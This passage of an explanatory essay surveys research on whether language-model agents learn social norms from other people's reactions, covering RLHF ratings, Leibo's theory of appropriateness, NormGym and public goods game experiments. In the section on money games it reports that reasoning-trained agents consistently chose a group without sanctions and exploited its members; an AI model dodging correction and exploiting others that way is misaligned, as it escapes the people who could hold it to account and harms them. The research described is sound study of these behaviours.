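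The argument that this training doesn't remove the limit is that ratings differ from sanctions. The neighbour objects to what happens in her own garden, while a rater judges something that happened to somebody else or to nobody. A rater who reads "he crossed her garden to get home" can't know that the bulbs were coming up. But the rater has no grudge against the man and labels acceptable walks as well as bad ones, so nobody has to guess what silence means. Ratings can be better evidence than scoldings when the rater knows enough to judge.

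The effort of objecting is harder to replace. In the earlier calculation, a scolding was better evidence the more effort it took the neighbour to give. A rater who must choose between two answers spends the same effort whichever she picks, so her choice doesn't show how much she minds. A company can ask her to rate how bad an answer is, but the company then relies on her description of a feeling instead of on something she gave up.

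Raters also don't take part in enforcing rules. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with Gillian Hadfield, describes an experiment that suggests this matters. One group judged whether the clothes in a picture had short sleeves, and another judged whether they broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was generally less likely to say yes. Hadfield thinks that people who know they are judging a violation also consider things like the fairness and stability of their society. A company that asks raters to describe behaviour, then treats their descriptions as judgements that it broke a rule, could therefore train a model that is stricter than the raters themselves.

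Hadfield sees values as the equilibria of a group, so she also objects to developers treating them as fixed facts to put into a model. People on a bus notice how others react when somebody swears or doesn't give up a seat, but a chatbot that answers questions gets no such reactions from a community. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Reading the Room* that RLHF aligns a model with individuals or an aggregate of individuals, not with the dynamics of a group.

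Suppose half the raters come from a street where each garden tile carries a penalty of 2, and half from a street where nobody minds. They compare the path with a walk that crosses one garden tile. The first half choose the path 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so the average is 69%. A single reward model fitted to this average gives a penalty of 0.8, which is wrong for both streets. Giving the model each rater's street as an input would fix this for these two streets, but not for a third street with no raters.

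RLHF therefore removes the limit for the judgements that developers collect. Most of the remaining objections are about whose judgements these are and when they were made, and developers could address some of these objections by asking the people affected and asking again later. But a model that arrives on the third street after its training has ended still has to learn from the reactions it gets there.

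### A scolding as part of the text

A language model may be able to do this without inferring a reward. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, models people as if they had a language model in their heads. In this model, people act by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A sanction is information that somebody adds to the context, changing which completion is likely.

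In their informal definition, a sanction makes the more likely of two acts the less likely one. Suppose a model that directs a delivery robot has a 70% chance of sending it across the garden and a 30% chance of using the path. When the line "The woman at number 12 shouted at the last courier who crossed her lawn" is added to the text, the chances become 20% and 80%. The line is a sanction because it changed which route was more likely. A formal definition of a sanction-sensitive agent requires only that remembering the reaction makes the act less likely, so it would also cover a frown that lowered the 70% to 60%.

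The sanction has no fixed number of points, and the woman didn't direct it at the robot. Leibo and colleagues hold that people learn from their surroundings whether a signal expresses approval or disapproval, and that this is a matter of convention. A model that has read many accounts of people shouting at trespassers may have learned what shouting usually means. It could then connect the reaction to the act without a designer writing a formula for it.

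One drawback is that a language model's assumptions about rudeness, effort and hostility are spread over billions of weights, whereas a designer can inspect those in the garden calculation. Another is that the effect lasts only while the line is in the context or the model can retrieve it. Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms that a person recalls explicitly from norms that repetition has made automatic, and compare the automatic ones to changes in a network's weights.

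They offer this as a theory of human behaviour, not as a method for training machines. They conjecture that a newcomer will adopt a group's existing norms by observing how its members sanction each other. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do this.

### Language models among strangers

These tests are few and recent. Wynn and colleagues and the NormGym team each describe their test as the first of its kind, and Hadfield is an author of both, so the results need independent confirmation.

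In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, a newcomer and two established agents discuss difficult exam questions. The established agents follow a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". They share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer follows the norm too, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms are arbitrary, and the models are unlikely to know them from training.

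A newcomer with a record of the last ten discussions largely failed to learn the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Adding a separate component that looked for a norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped a good deal, but the results varied widely with the type of norm and the model. One version of this component compared messages that had received answers with messages that had not.

The researchers then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. A habit that one agent has and the other lacks can't be the norm, since both get answers. But the newcomers copied these habits too, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. In one case, the norm was only to include a certain symbol, but the component concluded that messages also needed a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Versions that attended to the sanctions copied somewhat less.

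Wynn and colleagues also tried making this copying harder, by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the others time-consuming habits such as opening with a sonnet. In earlier studies, children copied pointless actions less when copying had a downside. The newcomers didn't become more selective, and their accuracy and compliance both fell steeply, by more than half with the strongest model. The word limit may explain part of the drop, since some of the norms call for long answers.

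NormGym gives a more favourable result on the same point. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the residents an extra habit that never drew a penalty. The model kept its perfect record on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. But all eight norms were the easiest for the model, and NormGym's red cross, which marks whoever breaks the norm, gives much more information than "No response."

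The results for different kinds of norm show where the models struggle. These are the shares of episodes in which each model finished its task without a violation, in the layout where it had learned the norm:

| What the norm governs | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which places people may enter | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| How or when a person may move | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| How people queue | 66.7% | 20.8% |
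| Who may use shared seats and doors | 30.3% | 48.5% |

Both did best on norms that depend only on place, such as staying off a garden, although Opus 5 did almost as well on queues. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 of the 200 steps, then levelled off before they were fully correct. The models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties after that, so they didn't lack evidence, and more scoldings of the same kind might not have helped.

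### Sanctions in games with money

Other researchers have put language models into public goods games like the one the students played. They measure whether sanctions change what agents contribute, a test that doesn't require the agents to work out an unknown norm.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents play in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round, the agents rated each other from −1 to 1. Poor ratings made an agent less likely to be grouped with well-regarded partners and could eventually lead to its exclusion. Agents that contributed less than their groups received worse ratings, but this sanction had little effect on what they gave next. In the researchers' statistical model, the correction was 0.068, while letting the group talk before contributing added 0.390. Asking each agent in private what others usually gave and what was acceptable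 raised contributions in all four models. The agents ran on small models, including GPT-4o-mini, so stronger ones might respond differently.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, offers one possible explanation. People's contributions usually decline over ten rounds as they learn what others do, but those of Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or rose, whatever the model's size. Teo concludes that the models recall a way of playing that suits the general type of game and don't revise it as the game goes on. Such agents would gain little from negative feedback from other agents.

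An agent may also avoid sanctions altogether, which gives others no chance to teach it by punishing it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game in which agents choose between a group whose members can punish each other and a group without sanctions. *PAVE* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment with such a choice, agents trained to reason at length consistently chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the other group and cooperated.

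Language models can also miss what a punishment shows about the punisher. In a 2016 study, people put more trust in someone who had punished a wrongdoer at their own expense. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated the study with language models. The agents had their partner's record of punishing in their context, but they trusted everyone equally unless the prompt told them to consider their partner's past behaviour.

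### Training a model to use reactions

If models don't use reactions well by themselves, developers could train them to. The small model that Li and colleagues trained for this had 4 billion parameters, and its success on new norms depended on which exercise it had practised:

| Exercise | Success on new norms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Choosing the norm from a list, given a history of interactions | 3.9% |
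| Choosing a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judging whether another agent's action breaks the norm | 0.0% |
| Choosing actions and judging others | 13.7% |

Training the model to judge others didn't help by itself, but it seems to have helped when combined with practice at acting. The model got better at the exercises, but this didn't enable it to learn a new norm from other people's reactions. The training was short and the model was much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so training a larger model for longer might work better.
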